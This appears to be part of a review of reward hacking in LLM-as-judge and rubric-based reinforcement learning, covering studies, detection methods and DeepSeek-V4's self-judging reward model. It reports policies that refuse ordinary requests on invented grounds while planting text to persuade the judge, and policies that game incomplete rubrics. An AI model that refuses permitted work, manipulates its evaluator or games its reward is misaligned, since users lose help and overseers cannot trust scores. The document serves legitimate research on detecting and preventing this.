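F_0 is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training, and F is the share it accepted late in training. An h of 0 means that the judge accepts the same share of wrong solutions as before, and an h of 1 means that it accepts all of them. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, were similarly good at separating right from wrong solutions at the start, with ROC-AUCs of 88.5%, 84.2% and 82.9%, but their values of h were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

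Wang's judges answered without writing anything first, which may explain some of their mistakes. The 7B judge accepted a solution that was right until its last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge that wrote out the sum would have had a better chance of catching the error.

### Reasoning judges as the reward

A study by researchers at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning before scoring prevents reward hacking on queries with no answer to check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set up the experiment as follows:

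1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, scored single responses from 0 to 9. Its scores served as the standard, in place of human ratings.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges wrote only the number. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss's reasoning as well as its scores, then had reinforcement learning that gave higher rewards for predictions closer to the real score.
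3. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. gpt-oss scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new queries.

Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them. But gpt-oss's scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges rose at first and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter one didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried. For policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gpt-oss's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

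The judges' agreement with gpt-oss on a fixed test set did not predict this. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss | gpt-oss's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with criteria by gpt-oss | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
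| 4B reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that was trained to imitate gpt-oss's reasoning led to high scores. Criteria written for each query improved agreement but didn't stop the hacking, at least when the judge couldn't reason about them before scoring.

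The researchers also varied how long the 8B judge reasoned, training versions that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The 43-token version led to more severe reward hacking, the 200-token version led to better policies on average, and the 982-token version led to the best scores from gpt-oss.

When the researchers read the responses behind this apparent success for reasoning judges, they found that the policy built on Llama 3.1 8B was refusing ordinary requests on invented grounds. It also added text meant to persuade the judge that the refusal was correct. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected followed this strategy. For example, the policy refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success, and gpt-oss gave the refusal a 9.

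The prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to responses designed to manipulate the judge. The researchers added more specific warnings and changed the prompt's format, but gpt-oss still failed to detect the strategy.

The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard v2, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 judged its responses against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used a similar strategy to reach 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. The effect depended on the policy, and those built on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

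A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges copied gpt-oss closely enough to share its weaknesses. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited flaws that gpt-oss didn't have, so the problem showed up in gpt-oss's scores, which couldn't happen when the policy exploited flaws that gpt-oss shared with a reasoning judge. The study therefore shows that reasoning judges better predicted gpt-oss's scores for unfamiliar responses, but not that they trained better policies for users.

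It also weakens the evidence from CE-RM's policy, whose largest gain was on the same creative-writing test. That policy trained for only 250 steps with a different reward model, so its writing may well have really improved. A high Arena-Hard score can't show whether it did, but having people read a sample of the responses could.

### Satisfying the criteria without answering well

A policy can also exploit the criteria, even if the judge applies them correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained on medical queries with the original model, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of queries when their prompt included the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. A stronger judge wouldn't fix this, because the criteria are incomplete.

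The way a program adds up the criteria can make the problem worse. Many systems check each criterion separately and calculate a weighted score:

reward = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the criterion's weight. Suppose the criteria for an answer about cooked rice are a safe time limit (weight 4), clear writing (2), a friendly tone (2) and storage tips (2). An answer that gives two weeks as the limit but meets the other three criteria gets 6/10, while one that meets only the time limit criterion gets 4/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that policies learn to make up for a missing critical item with easier ones, and proposes grouping criteria so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

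A generative reward model that writes one overall score can avoid this arithmetic by giving the unsafe answer a 2. But it may also give too high a score to an answer that does well on every minor point, and there is no formula to inspect for this error.

### Detecting and reducing reward hacking

Developers can look for reward hacking by scoring the policy's responses with a second judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using a stronger model from a different family and queries unlike those in the training set. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper also counts how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the second judge rejects.

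This check can fail. In the Meta and Yale study, two stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, gave high marks to manipulative responses. Both judges come from OpenAI, and one from another developer might have caught the problem, but Kohli's panel of nine judges showed that models from different developers also share many mistakes. Reading a few dozen responses would have revealed the manipulation within minutes and cost far less than the training run.

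Other researchers try to find weaknesses before or during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can tell exactly when a policy starts exploiting them. They use this setup to test an automated agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws in a particular judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

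Researchers have also proposed ways to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and the two methods could work together. Neither addresses a judge that misapplies good criteria. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest training judges on manipulative responses, updating their prompts and combining several judges, but they didn't test these ideas.

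Averaging several judgements from one model is a weak defence, because it doesn't remove the model's biases.

### DeepSeek-V4's use of a generative reward model

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model in its main training process, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models. DeepSeek prepares training data with written criteria for these tasks, and the generative model evaluates the policy's responses.

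The policy and the reward model are the same network. DeepSeek trains this network with reinforcement learning both to answer queries and to judge answers, so its judging can improve along with its writing. DeepSeek's report credits this design with very robust scoring and better performance from only a small set of human annotations, but gives no figures with these claims.

The description of DeepSeek-V4 doesn't specify whether its generative reward model scores each response alone or several together. DeepSeek trains with GRPO, which works with either. V4 is therefore evidence that generative reward models are practical at large scale, but not that scoring each response alone is.

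The scores also affect the released models indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match the specialists' output probabilities on text that the single model generates. This last stage replaced a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The final model doesn't optimise the reward directly in this stage, but it can still learn bad behaviour from a specialist that exploited the reward.

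When one network is both policy and judge, the policy can't become more capable than its judge, as it might with a frozen reward model. But if the network has wrongly learned that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, it will give that advice and then approve it. Joint training could also make the judge more lenient towards the policy's own style, and the human annotations are the main protection against that. DeepSeek could test for this leniency by having people and another company's model score the same responses at several points in training, and checking whether V4's own scores rise faster than theirs.

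Reasoning models have also served as judges in safety training. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), in which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used one successfully. Safety training often has a written policy that defines when to refuse, which gives the judge a clearer standard than a request for a good condolence letter does.
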